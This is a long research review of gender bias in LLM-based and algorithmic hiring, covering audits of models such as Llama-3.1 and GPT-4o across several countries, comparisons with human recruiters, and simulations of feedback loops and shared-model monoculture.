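1. Give each word in an advertisement a weight that is higher if the word appears often there and rarely elsewhere. The usual formula is the number of times it appears × ln(all advertisements / advertisements containing the word). A word in one advertisement out of a hundred has its count multiplied by 4.6, while a word in every advertisement gets a weight of zero.
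2. Use these weights to predict the model's probability of choosing the woman, with a method called the lasso. It minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

   Σ(*y* − predicted *y*)² + *λ* Σ|*β*|

Here *y* is the probability and each *β* is one word's coefficient. The penalty, with strength *λ*, reduces most coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of useful words.
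3. Run an ordinary regression on the remaining words, because the penalty also makes their coefficients too small.

The selected words explained nearly half of the variation in Llama-3.1's choices on advertisements the researchers had held back. The words' effects also correlated modestly with existing evidence on employers' stereotypes and on the terms that attract female applicants.

Some of the contrasts fall within a single field. In computing, women were linked to typing and word processing, and men to advanced coding and big data. A comparison of broad fields would not show this, just as the figure for all computer jobs does not show the difference between software testing and network architecture.

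The software favoured the woman when an advertisement offered flexibility, and the man when it mentioned frequent travel or night shifts. Real women prefer flexible jobs more often than men do, but Ms. X had not expressed any preference.

This method doesn't show that wording by itself changes the outcome. Advertisements for programmers mention coding, so Llama-3.1 may have responded to the occupation rather than the wording. A stronger test would be to rewrite advertisements for the same job in different styles and compare the model's choices. If wording does matter, an employer could reduce the bias by editing the advertisement.

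### Asking the model to be neutral

In *Automating inequality?*, asking the models for gender neutrality changed little, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. In the Japanese experiment, too, an instruction to ignore gender had almost no effect. Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on such instructions.

That is over seven times the 2.7% gap the instruction would need to correct, and in female-dominated occupations it added to an advantage women already had. An instruction that shifts every occupation in the same direction changes *a* but not *b*. Gerszberg and colleagues also found an overcorrection. With one of their prompts for reducing bias, an older model, LLaMA 13B, was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man.

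Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that an instruction that doesn't mention gender can greatly change how often a model chooses women. They told Llama-3.1 to answer as a recruiter with a particular personality. It chose the woman for 11% of jobs when playing a recruiter low in agreeableness, and for more than 95% when playing one high in openness. But when the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that women got half the callbacks, occupational segregation was higher than usual with the open personality and lower than usual with the disagreeable one.

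The disagreeable recruiter also refused more often to choose between a man and a woman, on the ground that choosing would be discriminatory. Refusals also rose when the researchers asked the model to imitate controversial historical figures, including Stalin, probably because those names triggered its safety training. Neither prompt would be a practical way to screen applicants, but both show that the model's average preference for men or women can change independently of how that preference varies between occupations.

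### Truck drivers in Mexico and graduates in Italy

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested one language model on more than 14,000 invented CVs, which covered six types of occupation and were designed to represent the Mexican labour market. They changed only the candidate's name and stated gender on each CV and compared the scores.

Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when the CV presented them as men, and men applying for jobs in nursing or primary teaching scored higher when it presented them as women. The Bocconi study found the same pattern, but here the text of the CVs never changed, so their wording can't be responsible. The exception was chief financial officer, where the model favoured women although men usually hold the job.

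One exception among six types of occupation is a large proportion. It may mean that the model treats well-paid professional jobs differently from manual ones. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that women's advantage grew with an occupation's pay, but not the Indian results, in which most models gave women the lower-paid jobs.

*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested which jobs GPT-5 suggests to people who have not yet applied, using profiles of Italian graduates under 35 that varied by gender and work experience. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly between women and men, and neither did the industries (*p* = 0.38, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time).

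The adjectives did differ by gender (*p* = 0.002), with GPT-5 tending to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic or analytical. This may do little harm if the model is used only for careers advice, since women and men get similar suggestions. It could matter more if a graduate pastes the description into a résumé, because the Bocconi experiments indicate that a screening model may respond to such wording.

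The lack of a significant difference in job titles is weak evidence that GPT-5 treats women and men equally. Its suggestions can vary widely between graduates, and a modest tendency to steer women toward different jobs would be hard to detect among so many possible titles.

### How far the studies agree

The table compares the four studies that say most about differences between occupations. The results for Wang and colleagues are for models after post-training.

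| Study | Labour market | How the model learned the gender | Average preference | Pattern across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating inequality?* | US | Stated, or by name | Almost none | Favours the majority gender |
| Wang and colleagues | US | Stated | Women | No significant trend with women's share |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | India | "Mr." or "Ms." | Men or women, depending on the model | Favours the majority gender |
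| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa | Mexico | Name and stated gender | – | Favours the majority gender, with an exception |

Carrasco Farré suggests that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, and they could explain some of the disagreement. Two teams could test the same model and reach different conclusions because they picked different occupations. If a test covered ten occupations with a gap of −2.7% and ten with a gap of +2.7%, the average would be zero, but with fifteen of the first kind and five of the second, it would be −1.35%.

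The choice of jobs can't be the whole explanation. All 22 models in Rozado's experiment favoured women across 70 occupations, and Wang and colleagues covered 177. With that many occupations, neither result seems to be due to an unlucky selection.

The choice of model probably affects the results most. In the Indian experiment, every model read the same advertisements about the same two candidates, yet Ministral hardly ever chose the woman and Gemma usually did. Even Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, two versions of one model, had pay gaps in opposite directions. Differences between countries are harder to judge because each team used its own models and task. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both the Bocconi study and the Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues. In the Japanese study, it was the only one of five models without a significant preference for women, but the two tests were too different for one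 model's results to show much about Japan or America.

The way a prompt conveys gender can reverse a result, as it did for GPT 5.4's pay recommendations. This doesn't explain why the two American studies in the table disagree, since both stated the candidate's gender, but they differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues built their candidates from official data, so no model could write a more stereotyped résumé for a woman, and they had the models choose between two people instead of scoring one.

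Small tests of a single occupation don't always follow the pattern either. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found a significant penalty for feminine profiles in writing web content for search engines, but in the Indian advertisements, writing was one of the skills that made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose the woman.

Some published averages may hide the same pattern. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gender gap in the test by Gao and colleagues, but it gave the man and the woman different answers in 7% of pairs, favouring the man about as often as the woman. That result could come from random variation or from a preference for men in some occupations and women in others. Sorting the pairs by occupation would show which explanation is right.

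The tendency to favour an occupation's majority gender is reasonably well supported, because it appears in three countries with different models and signals of gender, and it resembles the correlation in the biographies. There is weaker evidence about how common it is among the models employers use now. *Automating inequality?* is the best test of recent models, but its applicants were invented and its hiring decisions simulated. Running its résumés and Wang and colleagues' candidate profiles through the same models would show whether the two studies disagree because of the models or the task.

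## Software compared and combined with human recruiters

An employer deciding whether to use a biased model also needs to know whether its own recruiters would treat women any better.

### How employers treat women and men

Since the 1970s, researchers have run name-swap tests on employers by sending fictitious applications and counting callbacks, such as invitations to interview. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 of these experiments from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 applications. Employers once favoured men for stereotypically male and mixed jobs, but that preference disappeared and, from 2009, gave way to a slight preference for women. In stereotypically female jobs, discrimination against men stayed about the same.

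Dolan (2024), in *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*, reports that men's odds of a callback were on average 0.75 times women's in stereotypically female jobs and 0.97 times women's in all other jobs. Odds are the chance of getting a callback divided by the chance of not getting one. If 30% of women got a callback, about 24% of men would get one for a stereotypically female job and 29% for any other job. The 0.97 figure covers four decades and combines mixed jobs with stereotypically male ones, so women could still face a penalty in the most male-dominated jobs.

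The team also asked 312 researchers and 499 US adults to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how much bias against women remained. People who assume that software must be an improvement on prejudiced recruiters may also be overestimating how biased recruiters are against women.

*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 experiments, all in the United States, covering 243,202 applications. The table converts some of its results into men's callback rate divided by women's, so a figure below 1 means employers favoured women.

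| Occupation | Men's callback rate divided by women's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Administrative work | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Information technology | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.08 |
| Engineer | 1.58 | 0.84 to 2.97 |
| Lawyer | 1.75 | 0.76 to 4.06 |

Employers were more likely to favour women in occupations with more women, but an occupation's pay, prestige and skill level did not predict the gap between men and women. The evidence is much stronger for nurses than for engineers. The experiments on engineers are too small to show whether employers call back men far more often than women or slightly less often.

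Most of the language models tested across occupations also favoured the majority gender. Such models amplify the gender skew among equally qualified applicants, but they may only be reproducing the choices of human recruiters. It is not yet known whether the models are more biased than recruiters, because studies of models mostly measure scores, while field experiments on recruiters measure callbacks.

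Gender bias may vary with race differently in human recruiters and in software. Park and Oh found that White women had an advantage in female-dominated jobs but found no clear advantage for Black women. In two of the name-swap studies, by contrast, language models favoured women most strongly among Black candidates.

These experiments mostly predate applicants' use of chatbots, which people may judge differently in women and men. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) describes a think tank's survey in which 1,000 British adults judged the same résumé under the name Emily Clarke or James Clarke, knowing that the candidate had used AI. Those who read Emily's version were 22% more likely to question the candidate's trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt the candidate's competence. The respondents were members of the public, so recruiters might react differently.

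### Software and recruiters judge the same people

The strongest evidence that software can help women comes from a direct comparison with recruiters. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024: programmer, web designer and content creator. They asked most applicants to record answers to standard interview questions, and compared two sets of scores for 1,019 people who did so.

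One set came from a commercial tool on an interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used. The tool uses only the transcripts, and its developers trained it on over 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The other set came from four professional recruiters, who watched or listened to the recordings and applied the same criteria.

| Group | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the comparison | 41 |
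| Recruiters' top quarter | 37.1 |
| Software's top quarter | 51.9 |
| Software's top tenth | 57.8 |

The recruiters slightly amplified the gender skew among the people interviewed, and the software reversed it. The table has no row for the recruiters' top tenth because they gave so many candidates the same high score that their top tenth and top quarter were identical.

Because a shortlist with more women is not necessarily more accurate, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn a year later. Candidates whose software score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. The same difference in recruiters' scores corresponded to 3.9 points, which fell to 0.9 when the researchers included both scores in the same analysis. The software's scores predicted new jobs or roles about equally well for women and men.

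So the tool does not seem to have sacrificed accuracy to favour women. But finding a new job doesn't show that a person does it well. Other employers may also have screened the same people on the same platform, in which case the software was partly predicting its own later decisions.

The recruiters may have made up their minds early. Their scores for later answers correlated with their score for the first at above 0.80, while the software's scores for different answers correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.56.

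#### Algorithms tested on a firm's records

Software can also help women when it learns from an employer's own records. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested résumé-screening algorithms on data from a Fortune 500 firm's recruitment for professional services jobs. MIT Sloan describes three versions:

1. The static algorithm learned from past data and then stayed the same.
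2. The updating algorithm also learned, as the test went on, whether the applicants it selected for interview were hired.
3. The exploring algorithm did the same, but added a bonus for applicants whose quality it was unsure about.

The exploring algorithm ranks applicants by

score = predicted quality + bonus for uncertainty

In an invented example, an applicant with a common background has a predicted 20% chance of being hired and a bonus of 1 point. Another has an unusual degree, a predicted chance of 17% and a bonus of 6 points. The second applicant scores 23 points to the first's 21 and gets the interview. The algorithm then learns from the result, so it gives similar applicants a smaller bonus.

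According to Recruiting News Network, all three algorithms selected a higher proportion of women than the firm's recruiters had, but the exploring algorithm selected fewer women than the other two. The exploring algorithm raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected from 10% to 23%, while the other two lowered it. *Hiring as Exploration* reports that the exploring algorithm also improved the quality of the people selected, measured by how often they were eventually hired.

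The exploring algorithm may have selected fewer women because it gives a bonus to applicants who are unusual in the firm's records. If the firm already had plenty of data on women, applicants would get little or no bonus for being women. The algorithm had no instruction to favour women or minorities.

The two ordinary algorithms helped women, while Amazon's ranker, which also learned from past applicants, penalised them. The difference may come from what each algorithm had to predict. If recruiters set a higher bar for women at the résumé stage, the women who reach an interview will be unusually strong, and more of them will get offers. An algorithm that predicts offers among interviewed applicants can learn this, whereas one that predicts the recruiters' interview choices will copy the higher bar.

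This test was a simulation on historical applications, so the algorithms did not decide who got an interview. It measured quality by the hiring decisions of the firm's own staff, so any bias in those decisions would make the favoured group look better.

### People who see a model's score

Many employers use software to advise recruiters rather than replace them. The effect on women then depends on how far people follow the advice.

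In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) asked 507 US technology workers to rate real applicants for a web developer job on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of these evaluators had hiring experience, and they knew their ratings would affect who was hired. Each read the written interview answers and short profiles of two women and two men.

Evaluators who saw the applicants' first names gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6, a gap of 2.9 points (*p* = 0.03). The gap was 0.2 points among other evaluators, who saw the same material without names. Knowing the applicants' gender therefore seems to have lowered the women's ratings.

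A third group saw the names and a score from a commercial AI tool, which rated women and men about equally. Men's lead in this group was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that the AI score closed the gender gap, but the average ratings are weak evidence for this, because the fall in men's lead from 2.9 to 1.1 points could also be chance (*p* = 0.22 after adjusting for applicants' qualifications). The evidence is stronger near the top of the ratings, where the gap shifted by 6.6 points in women's favour (*p* = 0.02).

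The score made the most difference to the roughly 40% of evaluators who believed men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points below men without the score and 0.6 points below with it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it makes sense that information about individual applicants would matter most to people with a stereotype to correct.

Evaluators did not simply copy the tool's score, since only 8% of their ratings were within five points of it. They were also more likely to go below the score for a woman than for a man, so some of their original bias remained.

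#### When the model favours women

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports a gender gap in the model's scores but not in people's. In the online experiment, 1,191 British participants wrote short applications about their motivation and performance in an arithmetic task. Another 600 people acted as employers and scored the applications from 1 to 10, first alone and then after seeing GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o also scored them alone and after seeing the employers' scores. The table combines the paper's averages for different groups of women and men.

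| Who gave the score | Women | Men | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer alone | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Employer, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the employer's score | 6.2 | 6.5 | −0.3 |

On these figures, employers who had treated women and men equally adopted more than a third of the model's preference for women. GPT-4o also had the most consistent preference for women in the Japanese résumé study. But the figures should be read with caution. With this many participants, a 1.4-point gap should be far too large to be chance, yet the paper's tests of two similar gaps give *p*-values of about 0.09. Those tests compare ranks instead of averages, but that probably doesn't explain such a large discrepancy.

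In both experiments, people's decisions moved closer to the model's output. This helped women when an unbiased model advised biased evaluators, but introduced a gender gap when a biased model advised even-handed employers. Neither experiment shows whether recruiters would correct a model that marked women down. In a 2022 experiment, Peng and colleagues gave people suggestions from classifiers trained on online biographies like those in *Bias in Bios*. Some classifiers reduced the gender bias in the combined decisions and others increased it, so having a person make the final choice does not guarantee that bias is corrected.

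Recruiters may not notice how much a model affects them. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, who found that algorithmic recommendations influenced recruiters more than they admitted. They also cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who overruled automated recommendations tended to hire less productive workers. Telling recruiters to override the software more often could therefore make hiring worse, unless they know when it is wrong.

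### Who applies when software does the judging

Software can change women's share of a shortlist before it scores anyone, because some people apply only if they like the way an employer will assess them.

In the web developer recruitment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci invited 726 people who had expressed interest in the job to answer five written interview questions. They told some that AI would evaluate the answers and others that a hiring team would, and kept everything else the same.

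| Evaluator named in the invitation | Women who completed (%) | Men who completed (%) | Women among completed applications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 51.6 | 60.4 | 22 |
| AI | 69 | 48 | 29 |

More women and fewer men completed the application when they expected AI to assess it. In a separate survey, women working in technology were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI, which may explain the increase among women.

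The size of the effect is very uncertain. The published percentages imply that only about 50 women were in the AI group, and the true increase in their completion rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 percentage points. The rise in women's share of completed applications, from 22% to 29%, was not statistically significant.

Three members of the same team then ran the larger experiment with recorded interviews, and the effect did not recur. About 1,280 applicants learned that AI would assess their recordings, and about 1,250 learned that people would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Avery, Ip and colleagues found no sign that the type of assessment affected women and men differently.

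The recording was a much bigger deterrent. When the employer asked applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so, but 40% completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% for a live online one. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording, although they were about as likely to confirm their interest. Strong candidates also dropped out. Among applicants whose résumé scores were in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest but only 44% completed a recording.

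To find out why, the researchers showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to record their answers rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, against 7.8 for a live interview). They also thought the employer had invited a larger share of the applicants, which would lower their own chances.

#### The women who stay away

Irlenbusch and colleagues also found that AI assessment deterred people from applying. Their participants could take a guaranteed £4 or apply for a "job" that paid £16 to the highest scorer of four and nothing to the others. Applying paid more on average than the guaranteed £4 if the chance of coming first was above 25%.

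When GPT-4o replaced the human employer, the share of women who applied fell from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men from 33.1% to 30.0%. The paper describes the effect as stronger for women, but the declines differ by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. When the human employer decided after seeing GPT-4o's score, 31.0% of women and 32.4% of men applied, and neither decline was statistically significant. Hiding applicants' gender from the evaluators made no significant difference.

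The people who stayed away were mostly those who disliked competition. Earlier in the experiment, participants had chosen between payment for each correct answer and a tournament that paid only the winner. Among those who avoided the tournament, the application rate fell from 23.4% to 19.2% for women and from 20.3% to 15.8% for men. According to the paper's summary, non-competitive women applied least often, but under GPT-4o alone, non-competitive men did.

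Because everyone had written an application, the researchers could also see how GPT-4o would have rated people who did not apply. Non-competitive women expected an average score of 5.9 and got 6.2, the highest of any group. Non-competitive men got 4.9. An employer could therefore lose women whom its software would have rated highly.

However, these scores are averages for all the non-competitive women, most of whom would not have applied to a human employer either. The net fall was only about four women in every hundred, and the averages do not show whether those women were better or worse than the rest of the group.

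The three experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI assessment attracts or repels women. The web developer experiment and the recorded-interview experiment both used real vacancies. The recorded-interview experiment had far more applicants, so its finding of little difference between AI and human assessment is the safest guide to technology jobs. Applicants' knowledge of the software may also matter. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research by Ip and by Awad and colleagues in which the possibility of a biased algorithm discouraged women from applying, while a debiased algorithm removed the gender gap in applications.

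### When a less biased tool still leaves women worse off

A biased tool can still be less biased than the recruiter it replaces. Suppose a recruiter selects 20% of the women and 25% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.80 for women. If a tool selects 22% of the women and 25% of the men, its ratio is 0.88. For a single vacancy with the same applicants, switching to the tool would help women.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci make a similar argument with their own data. They combined their two experiments to estimate who would reach the top of the ratings. At the 90th percentile, AI assessment raised women's share by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, which implies a rise from about 5% to 12.5%. That is still well below women's 24% share of the people who expressed interest. The researchers also estimated the effect of a biased tool, and concluded that women would do worse than with no AI only if the tool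 were substantially biased against them. This assumes that applicants and evaluators would behave the same way if the tool were biased.

#### One tool, many employers

The comparison changes when many employers use the same tool, because a rejected applicant may not get an independent assessment elsewhere. In this invented example, each recruiter decides independently at the rates above, while the shared tool produces the same result for an applicant at every employer. The table shows the chance of at least one interview.

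| Applications sent | Recruiters: women | Recruiters: men | Impact ratio | Shared tool: women | Shared tool: men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 22% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 0.88 | 22% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 89% | 94% | 0.95 | 22% | 25% | 0.88 |

The tool is fairer than the recruiters when each candidate sends one application, equally fair when they send five, and less fair when they send ten. When decisions are independent, applying repeatedly narrows the gender gap in who gets any interview. With the shared tool, a woman's second application is no more likely to succeed than her first. The shared tool also makes both women and men much less likely to get an interview anywhere.

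Real tools are less extreme, and few pymetrics applicants were assessed by the same model twice. But the risk grows as a vendor's software is used more widely, and the platform in the recorded-interview experiment had already hosted more than 70 million interviews. An audit that compares the software with a recruiter one vacancy at a time would miss this effect and any change in the workforce used to train later models.

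#### A different pool of applicants

The comparison can also fail if the tool changes who applies. The number of women per man on a shortlist is

women per man shortlisted = women per man applying × (women's selection rate / men's selection rate)

Replacing the recruiter with the tool raises the last term by 10%, from 0.80 to 0.88. If the number of women per man among the applicants falls by more than about 9%, women will make up a smaller share of the shortlist than before, even though the tool treats female applicants better than the recruiter did.

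In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, GPT-4o assessment reduced the number of women per man by about 5%, which would cancel half of the gain. The recorded interviews reduced it by about 12%, which would more than cancel the gain.

The real software in the recorded-interview experiment had a much larger effect than the invented tool. The recruiters' top quarter had 0.59 women per man and the software's had 1.08, an increase of more than 80%. That would easily outweigh the loss of women who didn't want to record themselves. An employer could also try to avoid that loss by holding live interviews and giving the software the transcripts.

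## What repeated selection does to women's share of a profession

Biased shortlists change women's share of a profession slowly, as people leave and others take their jobs. Whether the share keeps changing depends mostly on who applies next.

### When each round supplies the next

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a severe case. The people whom their classifier correctly recognised in one round became the entire pool of candidates for the next. If *w* is women's share of the pool, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are women's and men's true positive rates, women's share in the next round is

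*w*′ = *w* *t*₁ / [*w* *t*₁ + (1 − *w*) *t*₂]

In the published formula, *t*₂ equals *t*₁ plus the gender gap, but by the paper's definition of the gap, it should be *t*₁ minus the gap. The plus is probably a misprint, because the paper's results show the imbalance growing.

As in the compounding theorem, each round multiplies the number of women per man by *t*₁ / *t*₂. With the bag-of-words rates for surgeons, 54.5% for women and 71% for men, this ratio is 0.768. If those rates never change, women's share falls from 14.6% to 11.6%, 9.2% and 7.2% over the first three rounds, and to 1.2% after ten.

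De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the simulation with their neural network, fitted a straight line relating the gap to women's share of an occupation, and took each round's gap from that line. The gap therefore widens as women become scarcer, so their share falls faster. If the surgeons' gap followed a line that reached zero at an even split, women's share after three rounds would be 6.7% instead of 7.2%. With the same line, men's share of mostly female occupations falls.

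The simulation has serious problems as a forecast. A profession replaces the people it loses, but the simulated pool only shrinks. At the fixed rates, 10,000 surgeons would become about 280 after ten rounds, and three of them would be women. An unchanged classifier also gives the same biography the same result each time, so a second round removes nobody unless the candidates are new. For the decline to continue, each new group of candidates must have the same gender mix as the people selected before them. De-Arteaga and colleagues assume this without testing it.

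### When applicants keep coming

Now change that one assumption, so that 14.6% of applicants are women every year, whoever got the jobs before. At the same rates, 11.6% of new surgeons are women. If a fraction *q* of the workforce leaves each year, with the same gender mix as those who stay, then

share after *t* years = *e* + (*s*₀ − *e*)(1 − *q*)^*t*

where *s*₀ is women's share at the start and *e* is their share of new entrants. With a tenth of the workforce replaced each year, women's share after ten years is 11.6 + 3.0 × 0.35, or about 12.6%. It approaches 11.6% and stops there, because replacing people no longer changes the mix once entrants and workforce have the same one.

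Women's share of the profession keeps falling only if their share of applicants falls too. The table compares the case where that share of applicants stays constant with one where it matches women's share of the current workforce each year.

| Years | Women in the workforce if applicants stay 14.6% women (%) | Women in the workforce if applicants match it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
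| 20 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 11.7 | 7.7 |

One round of the simulation replaces everybody in the profession, and at this rate refilling that many jobs takes ten years. Even the figures in the right-hand column therefore fall much more slowly than "ten rounds" might suggest.

Women's share can also rise while a tool is biased against them, so a rising share is not evidence that the software treats women fairly. If 30% of applicants were women, the same tool would reduce their share of entrants to 24.8%, but women's share of a workforce that was 14.6% female would still rise towards 24.8%.

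All these numbers come from treating a classifier's recognition rates as hiring rates, which is a large assumption. The 4.8-point gap in pass rates that the Bocconi researchers simulated for occupations with very few women is closer to a hiring decision. With half of the men passing, that gap turned an applicant pool that was 8% women into a shortlist that was 7.3% women. If everyone on the shortlist is equally likely to get a job and the supply of applicants stays the same, a workforce that started at 8% women would be 7.5% women after ten years. Women's share would fall further if employers were more selective. If only 20% of men passed and the gap stayed at 4.8 points, women would be 6.2% of the shortlist.

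### Several screens in a row

An applicant may have to get past an advertising system, a résumé screener and an online test. Each stage multiplies the number of women per man by the ratio of women's pass rate to men's, so small gaps compound. Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each would give an overall ratio of 0.73. Each stage would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the whole process would not, and an applicant pool that was 14.6% women would end up 11.1% women.

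That calculation takes each stage's ratio as given, but women who have passed a stricter first screen may do better than men at the next.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that stages that are each fair can be unfair in combination. In one of their examples, two groups each have an average pass rate of 75%. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing, while the second group is split evenly between people with a 50% chance and people who always pass. If applicants need to pass only one of two independent screens, 94% of the first group and 88% of the second succeed. If they must pass both, 56% of the first group and 63% of the second succeed, so the first group is now at a disadvantage.

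*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for a process with an interview stage and a hiring stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) found that there is no limit to how unfair even a two-stage process can become, and that simple audits can miss the unfairness. An employer that audits only its résumé screener doesn't know how the whole process affects women.

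Dwork and Ilvento also describe how a correction for gender can leave out some women. In their example, shops bid heavily to show advertisements to new mothers. An employer whose job advertisement reaches too few women raises its bids for women in general. The advertisement then reaches more women without children, but the shops still outbid the employer for new mothers. The overall figures for women and men look equal. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that if this went on for years, it could contribute to stalled careers among mothers.

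### Many employers using one model

Whether employers use the same tool also affects women's share of the people selected. If four employers used tools with the earlier surgeon rates but unrelated mistakes, 95.7% of the women and 99.3% of the men would be recognised by at least one tool, and women would be 14.1% of the people recognised. If all four used the same model, women would be 11.6%, as with a single employer. Real markets lie somewhere between these two cases, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

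Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a hiring model may not find employers better people. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own separate ranking, it would often get its first choice, because the other firm may have picked someone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result under two conditions:

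1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either one is better on average than its second choice.
2. The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms would rationally adopt, even though the firms would together hire better people without it. The algorithm can't be too accurate, since a perfect ranking would always pick the two best candidates.

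Later papers reach less pessimistic conclusions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared algorithm could pool the information in many separate ones. In its simulations, employers did best with such a pooled algorithm, slightly worse with separate algorithms and worst with an ordinary shared one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms choose strategically instead of following the algorithm's recommendation, since several firms gain little by interviewing the same applicant. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss and finds no grave risk in the kind of market it models.

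This debate is about the overall quality of hiring, not gender. A pooled algorithm could find excellent surgeons for every hospital and still miss women more often than men if the algorithms it combines share that fault.

### Retraining on the tool's own choices

The tool may also change over time if a vendor retrains it on records that its earlier recommendations helped create. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) calls the result a "runaway feedback loop" but doesn't measure it. In its example, a company is hostile to women, and the loop starts when a model trained to predict success there learns that women rarely succeed.

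Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop keeps amplifying a bias. They studied image-labelling models, not hiring tools. In their example, a collection of pictures shows female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and two thirds of the pictures are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new picture "nurse". If users post as many new pictures as there were originally, all labelled by the model, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, and after another batch of the same size to 89%. A model that instead gave the "nurse" label to a random two thirds of the new pictures would leave the share unchanged.

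New labels from people also limit the drift. If each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, Taori and Hashimoto prove that

total increase in bias ≤ [(*m* + *k*) / *m*] × *δ*

where *δ* is the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. If *δ* is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, bias can grow by at most 4 points, however many times the developer retrains the model. If people label a tenth, the limit is 20 points. In experiments, gender bias grew considerably in a task that involved labelling people's roles in pictures, while a simpler image task stayed stable.

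Human labels have the same effect here as the steady supply of applicants had for the surgeons, because the software has affected neither. But the limit applies only to drift away from the human labels, and in hiring those labels may be biased recruiters' decisions. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the pictures stay the same, whereas a hiring tool can change who applies. Employers also seldom learn how well a rejected applicant would have done.

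### Who applies and who trains

The decline in the right-hand column of the table would happen only if something led women to stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions affect who applies next, and notes that one group could disappear from the candidate pool. The experiments on whether AI assessment deters women gave conflicting results, and they measured reactions to a single vacancy, not to years of rejection.

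Biased hiring can also reduce women's share of a profession more slowly, by discouraging them from training for it. In an invented example, training costs $190,000 in fees and lost pay, and a job in the profession adds $400,000 to a person's lifetime earnings. The training is then worth $200,000 to a man with a 50% chance of being hired and $180,800 to an equally able woman with a 45.2% chance, so he would train and she would not. The lower chance would change the decision only for women whose training costs fall between $180,800 and $200,000.

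Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modeled a labor market in which two groups have the same spread of ability. Members of the group with fewer successful workers find it more expensive to gain skills, so fewer of them qualify, and the group's success rate stays low. An employer that ignores group membership and hires everyone above the same skill level can preserve this inequality indefinitely. Hu and Chen wrote about Black and white workers in the United States, but the mechanism could apply to women and men.

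Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to entry-level jobs. Employers must hire from each group in proportion to its share of the population, but can promote and rehire purely on performance. As more members of the disadvantaged group succeed, skills become easier for the next generation to acquire, until the two groups reach the same level and the rule no longer affects anyone's choices. In the model, this outcome makes some workers better off and none worse off, as long as employers still want more skilled workers than they can find.

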